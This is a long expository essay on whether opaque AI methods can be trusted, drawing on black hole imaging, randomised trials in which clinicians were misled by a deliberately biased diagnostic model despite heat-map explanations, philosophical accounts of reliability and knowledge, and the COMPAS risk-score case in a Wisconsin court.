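To illustrate robustness, Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, while the other represented whole populations and the travel between them. Both put the peak of the epidemic at about the same time, but the second put the share of people infected 5 to 10 percent higher. The researchers attributed this to its simpler assumptions about who meets whom, an explanation that required knowing how both simulations worked. Some of the evidence for reliability therefore comes from people who have looked at the code or the structure of the models, although Durán and Formanek describe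 that evidence as external to the simulation. The reader doesn't have to be one of those people, and nobody has to follow every step.

Goldman's original theory doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that scientists who rely on a checking procedure should be able to give reasons for thinking it works. Those reasons may depend on further methods, which also need support. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain ends.

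Durán and Karin Jongsma have since applied the view to medical AI.

### Four conditions for trusting a black box

Doboszewski and Elder take a similar approach, which they introduce with a search for asteroids in pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. In the search, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, which served as training data for a neural network. The network then searched the full archive and marked 2,487 new trails, of which the scientists confirmed 1,701, or 68 percent. Calculating this rate takes no knowledge of the network, yet it is a sound measure of how far astronomers can trust the network when it reports a trail. That is enough to refute the epistemic side of the strong claim. The rate doesn't show how many trails the network missed, but people could estimate that by searching a sample of the pictures themselves.

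Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for relying on an opaque method:

1. The training data are large and varied enough to cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of any bias that their choices may have introduced.
3. Researchers test the method in a domain they have already explored by other means before using it to draw conclusions there.
4. The results agree with those of independent methods or other independent evidence.

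The first three conditions are enough for familiar cases, such as repeated observations of the same black holes at the same resolution. The fourth is essential in new cases, where there are no established results for comparison. Doboszewski and Elder think that astronomers who meet these conditions have little reason to insist on explainable or interpretable models.

Independence matters a great deal for the fourth condition. Suppose each of three algorithms has a 1 in 10 chance of drawing a ring that isn't there. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three do so is only 1 in 1,000. If the errors all come from a shared assumption, the chance could still be 1 in 10.

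PRIMO has trouble meeting this condition because its simulations assume that the black hole in M87 has a mass of 6.5 billion suns, a figure that rests partly on the 2019 analysis of the same observations. Agreement with the earlier image is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. However, PRIMO has done well in other tests. A version trained on one value for the black hole's spin could reconstruct simulated images with other values. Even a version trained on random blobs instead of black holes gave accurate images, though it needed more basic images.

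The finest details in PRIMO's image are too small for the telescopes to resolve, so no independent method can yet confirm them. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that nobody should treat these details as reliable. Medeiros and colleagues also published a version blurred to the telescopes' normal resolution, which is easier to defend.

To check the first two conditions, somebody needs to know what the training data contained and what choices the developers made. Checking the fourth requires knowing whether two methods share assumptions. So of the five things one might want to see inside a system, people need to examine the data, but not the learned model or the single computation.

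### The simulations that astronomers do need to understand

Doboszewski and Elder found a more worrying kind of opacity in the physical simulations of Sagittarius A*, which don't involve machine learning. The EHT collaboration compared these simulations with eleven observed facts, including the source's size, brightness and variability. None of the standard models matched all eleven, though two matched the nine that don't concern variability. Six more experimental models matched all eleven at first, but each failed at least one test in longer simulation runs.

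A model can fail a test without being opaque, but here the scientists can't tell why the models fail. The physics may be incomplete, someone may have measured or applied one of the eleven facts incorrectly, or the calculations may not be precise enough. Testing one part at a time is also hard, because astronomers use the simulations to work out the properties of Sagittarius A* and use those properties to test the simulations. For the black hole in M87, by contrast, a clear group of models fits the observations.

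The image of Sagittarius A* doesn't depend on these simulations, but its physical interpretation does, including conclusions about the black hole's mass. A version of PRIMO for Sagittarius A* would have the same problem, because the real black hole probably differs from everything in its training data. This corresponds to the case in the four-pixel example where the true picture is 1, 1, 5, 3.

Outside tests showed that the simulations were inadequate, but not what to change. Such tests are enough for deciding whether to believe a simulation, but repairing it requires knowing how its assumptions affect its results.

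### Reliable under what conditions?

Doboszewski and Elder discuss a cosmology project in which researchers trained a model on galaxies from simulated universes. The model could estimate the density of matter in the whole universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10 percent. But a model trained on one family of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA, and vice versa. Tests on more galaxies from the same family would not have revealed this. The pneumonia models had a similar weakness, since all the test patients were in hospital.

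This is a serious difficulty for computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek say a process that is reliable in one situation is likely to be reliable in a similar one, and they warn against moving a successful method to a completely different field. But two situations can look alike and still differ in something the method depends on, and such a difference is hard to recognise without knowing what the method has learned. In the cosmology project, the network failed to transfer, and its opacity makes it difficult to say why.

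The researchers discovered the failure by testing, without looking inside the network, which is a good argument for testing under varied conditions. But they could do this only because they had a second family of simulations with known answers, and nobody has such answers for the real universe. Doboszewski and Elder's third condition addresses this problem cautiously by restricting opaque methods to familiar territory unless independent evidence is available, though people must still judge whether a territory is familiar.

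### Prediction and understanding

Scientists may learn what is there from a reliable method without understanding why. In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, Sullivan (2022) argues that opacity is less of an obstacle to understanding than "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. In the asteroid search, the link is strong because astronomers already know how an asteroid leaves a trail in a picture. The link was weak in the pneumonia case because survival in hospital was poor evidence of how a patient would do at home.

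Sullivan thinks people need to know only the general features a model relies on, not its inner details. She expects interpretability techniques for black boxes to identify those features, so her account still depends on a partial look inside the model.

Emanuele Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* argues that whether opacity is a problem depends on what scientists are trying to achieve. Biologists who want to explain a cancer try to show how particular molecules and processes work together. Machine learning models tend to perform better with more features, but one with very many parts is practically impossible to turn into such an explanation. Biologists who want to sort tumours into types can use the same kind of model without this difficulty, because they can compare its categories with clinical and laboratory measurements.

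According to Ratti, scientists have epistemic control over a tool to the extent that they can meet two conditions. "Tracking" means that the tool's behaviour conforms to the standards of their field, and "tracing" means that somebody can explain how it works in the field's own terms. Humphreys worried that computers were pushing humans away from the centre of science. Ratti replies that people still choose the problem, the data and the measure of success, even when they can't interpret what a network has learned.

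The choice of a measure can determine which of two systems counts as better. A common one, the F-score, combines precision P (the share of the system's alarms that are correct) with recall R (the share of real cases that it finds):

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

A larger β gives more weight to recall. Suppose one tumour classifier has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, while another has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. With β = 1, both score 0.72. With β = 2, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.82. With β = 0.5, the first scores 0.82 and the second 0.64. As in the pneumonia project, the choice of β depends on how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm.

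Ratti adds that control is only partial, because tools also influence what scientists aim for. If a tool is good at sorting tumours but doesn't help explain them, biologists may gradually do more sorting and less explaining. A reliabilist can establish that the sorting is accurate, but that doesn't settle whether biology should move in that direction.

### What a mistake would cost

The choice of β is another case of inductive risk, like a hospital's decision about which patients it would be worst to overlook. A simple calculation shows how the cost of an error affects how much evidence is enough. Let p be the probability that a result is true, a the cost of accepting it if it is false, and r the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)a < pr, which means:

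p > a / (a + r)

If wrongly accepting a result is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a probability just above 0.5 that the result is correct is enough to accept it. If wrongly accepting it is 99 times worse, the probability has to be above 0.99. Stricter standards can require much more testing. To be 95 percent confident that a method is wrong less than 1 percent of the time, researchers need about 300 independent tests without an error. For 0.1 percent, they need about 3,000.

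Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, applies this idea to the use of opaque models to explain and understand the world. She argues that non-epistemic values, such as concern about harm, affect how serious the opacity is even if the researchers' interests stay the same. When errors have worse consequences, researchers need stronger evidence connecting the model to the world (which she calls the external problem) and more transparency about the model's inferences (the internal problem).

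The argument about evidence is convincing, but the need for more transparency is less obvious, since researchers might meet a higher standard just by running more tests. Sullivan replies that understanding something requires more when the stakes are higher. She compares a website that recommends news articles with one that recommends doctors. For the news site, "users like you also enjoyed this article" seems a good enough explanation. Choosing a doctor can be a matter of life and death, so Sullivan thinks a user understands the recommendation only if they can answer more questions about what the site would have recommended if things had been different.

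If a person needs to know more about a system when its errors are costly, the same system becomes more opaque to her as the stakes rise. One might object that she understands no less than before and only needs to understand more, but this makes little practical difference for judging opacity. The asthma rule is also a practical reason to want transparency when errors are costly.

Sullivan's argument also limits what one can conclude from black hole imaging. Doboszewski and Elder are optimistic that if people can establish the reliability of opaque methods in such a difficult field, they can do so in many others. Black holes are difficult to study, but mistakes about them do little harm compared with mistakes in medicine. Errors in astronomy can still set science back. For example, researchers with the BICEP2 telescope announced signs of gravitational waves from the early universe in 2014,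 but others could not reproduce the finding.

### Who answers for the tool?

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) raises an objection that applies even if an opaque method is very reliable. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues whose work they can't check. Many philosophers think this is acceptable only because scientists can trust those colleagues to be honest and careful. This kind of trust is more than the reliance a climber places on a rope, because a colleague can betray it, whereas a rope that breaks can only disappoint the climber.

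Scientists also use instruments they don't understand, but on this view they trust the people who built the instruments and know how they work. No one has that knowledge of an essentially opaque AI system, so even its developers can't fully answer for how it reaches its results, including any value judgements built into it. Koskinen illustrates the danger with a small printed patch that makes image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster, for reasons that aren't entirely clear.

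She thinks Durán and Formanek describe scientific practice well, but that they don't distinguish trust from reliance or say who is responsible. She also considers treating a scientist and their AI system as a single agent, since people don't fully understand their own minds either. But scientists normally have to justify a claim publicly, in a way that doesn't depend on what went on in anyone's head, and this may not be possible if the claim comes from an opaque system.

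Independent checks partly answer this worry. If a standard algorithm produces the same ring as a neural network, astronomers can defend the ring publicly without mentioning the network. They can also take responsibility for choosing the network and testing it properly. Koskinen might reply that this is still less than the full, informed responsibility the builder of a traditional instrument can take. However, she agrees with the philosopher Eamon Duede that an opaque system causes no such worry if it only suggests ideas that people then test by other means. Astronomers can use the finest details of PRIMO's image this way, as predictions to test with a larger array of telescopes.

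## Clinicians given a biased diagnostic model and its explanations

Astronomers can compare a neural network's image with one from a standard algorithm before they publish either. A hospital doctor whose patient is struggling to breathe has less time and usually no second algorithm. Many people propose showing the doctor an explanation with the system's output so that she can tell when the system is wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration has encouraged this in its guidance for developers of medical AI. A randomised trial tested whether such explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model.

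### A trial with a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on acute respiratory failure, a condition that is hard to diagnose. It can result from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways), and a patient may have more than one of these. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read short case descriptions with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each of the three causes was.

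Each clinician diagnosed two patients without a model as a baseline. For six more patients, the clinicians also saw a model's scores, which came from a standard model for three patients and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the scores and 226 to see explanations as well.

The University of Michigan press release *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps that coloured the parts of an X-ray the model relied on. A biased model's map might highlight low bone density, which is common in old age but is not a sign of pneumonia.

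The table gives the results. The last column adds each change to the baseline.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in percentage points (95% interval) | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No model | | 73.0% |
| Standard model, scores only | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 77.4% |
| Biased model, scores only | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | 63.9% |

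With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps may have lowered accuracy slightly, or they may have restored a good part of the accuracy lost with the biased model. They clearly did not restore all of it, since accuracy with the maps was still well below the baseline. The 1.5 points that the maps seemed to add with the standard model could easily be chance too, because the two intervals overlap widely.

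### What a heat map leaves the doctor to work out

A simple way to make a heat map is to cover the picture one patch at a time and record how far the score falls. Suppose a model gives an 84-year-old woman a pneumonia score of 85. Covering the left lung in the picture lowers the score only to 83, but covering the spine lowers it to 55, so the map colours the spine.

Her doctor has to know that the colour marks what influenced the score, which may not be where the disease is. He knows from his training that doctors don't diagnose pneumonia from the spine. He then has to realise that bones can reveal a patient's age, and that a model may have learned to treat old age as a sign of pneumonia. If he has never heard of models doing this, he may take the coloured spine for a quirk of the display, or wonder whether the model detected something he missed. Doctors had less to work out with the readable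 pneumonia model of 2015, because its suspicious curve was labelled "asthma".

According to the trade news site Healthcare Dive, nearly 67 percent of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased. The participants treat such patients for a living and got almost three quarters of the diagnoses right without help. Knowledge about models is separate from medical knowledge, and years of practice on a ward may not provide it.

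The figure doesn't prove that poor literacy caused the errors. To show that, one would need to know whether the third who were aware of bias did better than the rest. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers suggested two other possible reasons, that clinicians need more practice with explanations and that pictures may be a poor way to explain a model. They thought written descriptions might work better. The trial tested only one kind of explanation, in 2022, so it can't show how clinicians would respond to explanations in plain language.

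It does show that a person can receive information about how a system works without the system becoming less opaque to her for the purpose at hand. The clinicians could see which part of the image had affected the model's score. But they needed to recognise when to ignore that score, and the map was apparently not enough for most of them to do so.

### Hiding the wrong answers

A later study by much the same team, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), tried a different protection. A filter withheld predictions that were likely to mislead, and the clinician saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could build a filter that caught every wrong prediction. To make it more realistic, they also let it withhold some correct ones, about 11 percent of the total.

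The 259 clinicians came from nine states and chose treatments as well as diagnoses. Each treated three patients without a model and six with one. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 125 saw every prediction, and 134 saw only the predictions that the filter did not withhold. The next table covers only decisions about conditions where the filter would withhold the prediction.

| What the clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated a condition that was absent | Left a real condition untreated |
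|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The misleading prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points, close to the loss in the earlier trial, although the two studies measured different things. Withholding the predictions recovered some of that loss, and the remaining gap of 7 points from the baseline was not statistically significant. It also brought unnecessary treatment back to normal, but clinicians still left about as many real conditions untreated as when they saw the wrong predictions. Failing to treat may be the more dangerous mistake in acute respiratory failure.

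Before they could continue, clinicians in the filter group had to tick a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe" that the patient had the condition. Many seem to have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Jabbour and colleagues can't be certain that everyone understood the message. Another possible cause is that conditions with a visible score came to mind more easily than those without.

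The study also provides weak evidence about literacy. Among the 78 clinicians who had used a decision support tool in their practice, accuracy returned fully to the baseline when the filter was on. Among the 181 who hadn't, it recovered by only 3 of the 12 points they had lost. But experience made little difference when the wrong predictions were visible, as accuracy fell by 9 points in the first group and 12 in the second. Having used a tool may help clinicians interpret a withheld prediction without helping them judge when to doubt one they are shown.

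The length of medical training seemed to matter more in that situation. Physicians lost 10 points to the wrong predictions, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 18. The researchers did not test any of these group differences for significance. Clinicians with AI experience were also older and more often physicians, so it's hard to separate the effects of AI experience and medical training.

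Both studies used written cases. Jabbour and colleagues point out that clinicians may feel more pressure to be right with a real patient, which could change how much they rely on a model.

### Believing an output and acting on it

If explanations don't reliably expose a bad model, doctors might do better to ask for evidence that the model is good. Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend this approach for medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They rely on computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable process justifies belief in its outputs, and apply it to an imagined system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the system is reliable, they argue, hospital staff are justified in believing that a dose is right, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

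They doubt that explanations can provide this justification. A heat map comes from a second algorithm, and a doctor who can't survey the diagnostic model usually can't survey that algorithm either. It might ignore variables that matter or group things misleadingly. She therefore has to decide whether to believe the map before she can use it to judge the model.

The 2023 trial supports Durán and Jongsma's scepticism about heat maps, but for a different reason. According to the university's account, the maps did highlight irrelevant features such as bone density, but the clinicians still made mistakes. The regress from one algorithm to the next also looks less serious than Durán and Jongsma suggest, because their own theory could stop it. Researchers can train a model to rely on age, check whether the heat map highlights the bones, and repeat the test with other known faults. If the maps usually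 pass, a doctor has the same kind of reason to believe a map as to believe a recommended dose. Durán and Jongsma's theory allows for this, since they accept transparency as one more indicator of reliability.

A bigger difficulty is that reliability is an average. Suppose a model is right about 90 percent of patients under 80 and 50 percent of older ones, and that 100 in every 1,000 patients are 80 or older. It makes 810 + 50 = 860 correct diagnoses, so it is right 86 percent of the time, but its diagnosis of an 84-year-old is as likely to be wrong as right. Her doctor needs the figure for patients like her, and has to know to ask about age. Reliability can vary as much between patients in one ward as it does between hospitals. Durán and Jongsma recognise the variation between hospitals, and cite IBM's cancer system Watson for Oncology, which performed differently in New York and Copenhagen.

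Durán and Jongsma think that a doctor's justified belief in an algorithm's output does not settle what the doctor should do. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the output, and making the algorithm more accurate would not resolve which risk they should take.

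For similar reasons, the two think that people blame opacity for problems with other causes. A system that recommends only the treatment with the longest expected survival doesn't serve a patient who cares more about avoiding pain, and it would be just as bad if everyone could read its code. A ranked list of treatments, with their risks, would help her more. They also think that opacity doesn't excuse the doctor from responsibility. Doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, though few could fully explain how one works.

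They conclude that the epistemology of algorithms is "prior to" their ethics. The question of whether a doctor may give a treatment arises only once she has good grounds for thinking it will help.

### Objections in the same journal

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept that believing a patient has cancer is different from being justified in giving chemotherapy, but they doubt that the line is always so clear. A system that seems only to diagnose may contain a judgement about what counts as a normal body. One that recommends chemotherapy may be built on a trade-off between survival and pain that neither doctor nor patient would choose, and if the system is opaque, they can't discover this. Opacity then interferes with the deliberation that Durán and Jongsma rely on to get from belief to action.

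This objection seems right about recommendations, but it justifies seeing only part of the system. To learn whether a system ranks treatments by length of life, a doctor needs to know the target variable but not the weights. The premature baby's case is even easier, because the system outputs a risk and the doctors do all the weighing themselves.

Véliz and colleagues also consider how a reliable system could become unreliable. They imagine a neighbourhood with a toxic factory, where a system rightly leans towards diagnosing severe cancer when a scan is unclear. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the system may keep leaning that way, and some residents may have operations for tumours that would never have harmed them. These mistakes are hard to notice because a patient who is well after an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues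 think that only randomised trials, not the usual signs of reliability, would reveal the overtreatment. A hospital that knew the model used postcodes would at least have a reason to check its diagnoses when the factory closed.

People tend to overestimate the reliability of decision support systems, which Véliz and colleagues call automation complacency. In their commentary, they wondered whether transparency might offer some protection against this, since a doctor who can retrace a recommendation is easier to hold to account for following it. Heat maps gave no clear protection in the 2023 trial, but their suggestion remains open because a heat map does not let anyone retrace a recommendation, and no participant had to defend a decision to a colleague or a court.

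Durán and Jongsma answered the commentaries in *Response to our reviewers* (2021). They agree that doctors need not become programmers, but argue that a doctor should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure, and understand the input data and their quality. She should also watch for a decline in her own skills. They add that doctors are responsible for preventing harm as well as answering for it afterwards.

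This list is sensible, but its first item, judging whether an output was reasonable, is harder than it looks. The clinicians in the trial had to do this with the biased scores, and on average they did it badly. Under reliabilism, doctors don't have to follow the calculation, but they still seem to need either some idea of how models fail or somebody else to keep the bad models away from them.

### A patient who refuses blood transfusions

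Three years later, Durán took a different view of which question comes first. In *From ethics to epistemology and back again*, Pozzi and Durán (2024) criticise what they call the informativeness account, in which findings about a system's reliability inform the ethical assessment but not the other way round. Their main example is the map of six concerns by Mittelstadt and colleagues, which lists epistemic and normative concerns separately. They argue that ethical considerations should sometimes change what a doctor believes.

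In their example, a reliable system diagnoses a patient with melanoma, a skin cancer, recommends chemotherapy, and gives a good explanation. But chemotherapy often causes anaemia, which may require a blood transfusion, and this patient's values rule out transfusions. According to Pozzi and Durán, the doctor may still believe chemotherapy is the best treatment biologically, but she is no longer justified in believing it is the best treatment for this patient overall. They want the system to take in the patient's values and produce a new recommendation, perhaps surgery.

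One could object that the patient's refusal leaves the original belief unchanged and raises a different question. "Best for survival" and "best overall" are different claims, and only the second involves a value judgment. On this reading, the example shows that recommendations mix facts and values, as Véliz and colleagues said, but the facts can still come first.

The objection underestimates the example, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 70 percent of patients survive five years with chemotherapy and 60 percent with surgery, which in this case needs no transfusion. Of those who have chemotherapy, 40 percent need a transfusion, and without one only 20 percent of this group would survive. For a patient who refuses transfusions, the chance of surviving with chemotherapy is:

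0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50

Surgery now also gives the patient a better chance of survival. The 70 percent figure applied to patients who would accept blood, so a doctor who ignores this patient's values also misjudges the patient's chance of survival. Still, the calculation uses the refusal only as a fact about what treatment the patient will receive, and it would come out the same if the hospital had run out of blood. The doctor has to respect the refusal for a separate, ethical reason.

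Pozzi and Durán think the doctor may not be able to simply overrule the system, because some systems have in practice replaced doctors' judgement. They point to American drug monitoring programmes that predict which patients will misuse opioids. Doctors can't see how these programmes classify people, but are expected to act on the results, and some patients have lost their medication. The vignette studies suggest that doctors may defer to a system even when they don't have to.

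In their view, the patient also suffers another kind of wrong. They borrow the philosopher Miranda Fricker's distinction between an informant, who actively tells others what she knows, and a mere source of information. A system that analyzes the patient's mole but cannot take into account what she says about transfusions treats her only as a source, however accurate its predictions are.

### Whether the doctor knows

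Suppose an opaque system correctly predicts that a patient's breast cancer is unlikely to return. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that her doctor still doesn't know the cancer is unlikely to return, even with good evidence that the system is reliable.

They rely on a condition for knowledge that philosophers call safety, under which a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false. Someone who happens to read the right time from a stopped clock has a true belief but fails this condition, because the same clock would have misled her a few minutes later. In their example, the stakes are high, systems sometimes malfunction, and the doctor has no way to check the output. From his perspective, his belief in the output could easily be false, so when it is true he has been lucky and does not have knowledge.

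Later events may not help him check such a prediction either. If a system gives a patient a 10 percent risk and her cancer returns, the 10 percent may still have been correct. The 2023 trial also helps show how luck could play a part, since a clinician who benefited from the standard model's score for one patient might have been just as ready to believe the biased model's score for the next.

The argument is compatible with reliabilism as a theory of justification, because people can be justified in believing something they don't know. It is harder to reconcile with Durán and Jongsma's ethics, because they describe "justified knowledge" as necessary before a doctor acts. If opaque systems never provide knowledge, that condition is never met, and doctors are never permitted to act on such systems. It seems better to weaken the condition. Doctors treat people every day based on tests that are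 sometimes wrong, and they appear to need only a well-supported probability and some precaution against error.

The argument may not apply equally to laboratory tests. A doctor can't check a blood count herself, but she can send a second sample, whereas running an opaque system again on the same data will normally just repeat any mistake.

### Deferring to experts

Patients are in a similar position when they listen to their doctors. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, observes that people constantly rely on expert reasoning they can't follow, for example when they leave their homes because forecasters expect a hurricane. To follow a doctor's reasoning completely, a patient would need much of the doctor's training. Ross considers it reasonable and ethically responsible to defer in such cases, and thinks people gain knowledge this way.

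If she is right, a doctor's inability to follow the reasoning can't be what keeps the doctor from knowing. Schmidt and colleagues also mention high stakes and the inability to check, but patients with a serious diagnosis often face both. So either patients don't know what their doctors tell them, which is hard to accept, or trusting a doctor must differ in some relevant way from trusting a system.

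Ross uses the comparison as a blueprint. She argues that people demand transparency mainly as a proxy for trustworthiness, and that an opaque system may be acceptable if they can establish its trustworthiness in another way. Insisting on transparency could rule out the most powerful systems, which tend to be the least comprehensible and could do the most good in fields such as health.

*When the Algorithm Speaks First*, an article on how AI affects clinical judgement, accepts that human expertise is opaque too. A specialist who recognises a lesion at a glance can't give her reasons, and the colleague who accepts her report can't reconstruct them. But the article holds that in clinical diagnosis a colleague's opacity differs from a model's, partly because a colleague can be questioned and held accountable. A doctor can ring a radiologist to ask whether a shadow might be an old scar, and learn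 something from how long she hesitates.

Another article, *Critical Engagement*, proposes making models more like such colleagues. It argues that transparency lets doctors assess a model's reasons as they would a person's and revise their own judgement accordingly. The failure of heat maps doesn't refute this idea, because colouring the spine on an image doesn't give doctors a reason to assess. But it does suggest that how doctors respond to explanations needs attention too.

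Deferring sensibly to an expert also requires some knowledge about the expert. Patients with no medical training still know not to ask a heart surgeon about their teeth. Most of the clinicians in the 2023 trial did not know that a model could be systematically wrong about one group of patients, so they had little idea when to stop deferring to it. A hospital could partly make up for this by appointing someone to test each model on the hospital's own patients, answer doctors' questions about it and switch it off if necessary.

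## A secret risk score in a Wisconsin court and a fraud system in a Dutch one

A patient can usually turn down the treatment that a model recommends, but people being sentenced by a court or investigated for fraud by a government have no such choice. Two courts have ruled on systems used for these purposes without being able to inspect them. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to use a risk score whose formula is a trade secret. In 2020 a Dutch court found that the law behind a fraud detection system violated human rights. The government had refused to reveal how the system worked.

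### What Eric Loomis could see of his score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a tool that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: risk before trial, the risk of any new crime and the risk of a violent crime.

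*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Supreme Court of Wisconsin opinion by Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, describes how the tool was used in Loomis's sentencing. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for the sentencing judge included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis received six years of confinement and five years of supervision.

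Northpointe does not disclose how COMPAS weighs its factors or calculates its scores. But Loomis had his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often the police had arrested him (12 times). So he had much of the input to a single computation and its result, but not the learned model. He also knew little about the data. David Thompson, an expert witness for the defence, testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

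The secrecy also affected an argument about gender. Loomis believed COMPAS counted being a man as a risk factor. The state believed it scored everyone the same way and then compared each person with others of the same gender. These methods can have opposite effects. Suppose a man and a woman have identical long criminal records. If COMPAS adds points for being male, the man gets the higher score. If it ranks people within their own gender, he may get the lower one, because a long record is less unusual among men.

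The court didn't settle which account was right. It held that using gender makes the scores more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown the judge relied on his gender. The accuracy argument is convincing for the first method, since men reoffend more often on average, but less so for the second, which might hide that difference.

### What the Wisconsin court allowed

Loomis argued that the score violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. In earlier cases, courts had ruled for defendants who never got to see reports that judges used against them. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin thought his case was different, because he had the same assessment as the judge. He could correct the answers about his record and point to other facts that made the scores look wrong. He could do both, but if the formula gives far too much weight to arrests, confirming that there were 12 of them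 doesn't correct that weight.

Loomis also argued that a score derived from groups can't support an individual sentence. According to the Department of Corrections's guidance, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even without a violent offence. The department expects staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases. The court concluded that a judge could consider the score along with facts about the individual.

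The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and on what conditions. Judges may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. It can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

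These uses are hard to keep apart, because a judge who decides that somebody can't live safely in the community has usually decided on prison. Loomis's judge had mentioned the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence anyway, partly because the judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

Any report that contains COMPAS scores must now warn the judge that:

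- Northpointe has kept the weights and the calculation secret.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet checked it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant updating.
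- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The warnings give a judge reasons for caution but no way to correct a score. A judge who learns that COMPAS may overstate the risk that minority offenders pose still can't tell whether a defendant's score of eight should be a seven or a four.

Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it works and got few answers, yet the majority refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2017.

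### An audit from outside, and the vendor's reply

The warning about minority offenders drew on an investigation from less than two months earlier by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, whose *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) also mentions it. Jeff Larson, Julia Angwin and their colleagues had obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and used public records to find out who faced new charges within two years. They treated a score of five or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes their method.

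| Broward County, two-year results | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a score of 5 or more | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a score below 5 | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a score of 5 or more, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The journalists concentrated on the first two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been given a high score. Among those who did, white defendants were more likely to have been given a low one. Northpointe replied that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everyone. COMPAS did reasonably well by that standard, because Black and white defendants with high scores reoffended at similar rates, as the last row shows.

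Both sides' percentages were correct, but they were calculated for different groups of people. The journalists calculated what share of the people who did not reoffend had high scores, while Northpointe calculated what share of the people with high scores reoffended.

### Why the two measures conflict

A short calculation shows that these measures can't both be equal across groups in most realistic cases. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published it in 2017, in a paper about COMPAS. It needs four quantities for each group:

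- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score labels low-risk.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the score labels high-risk.

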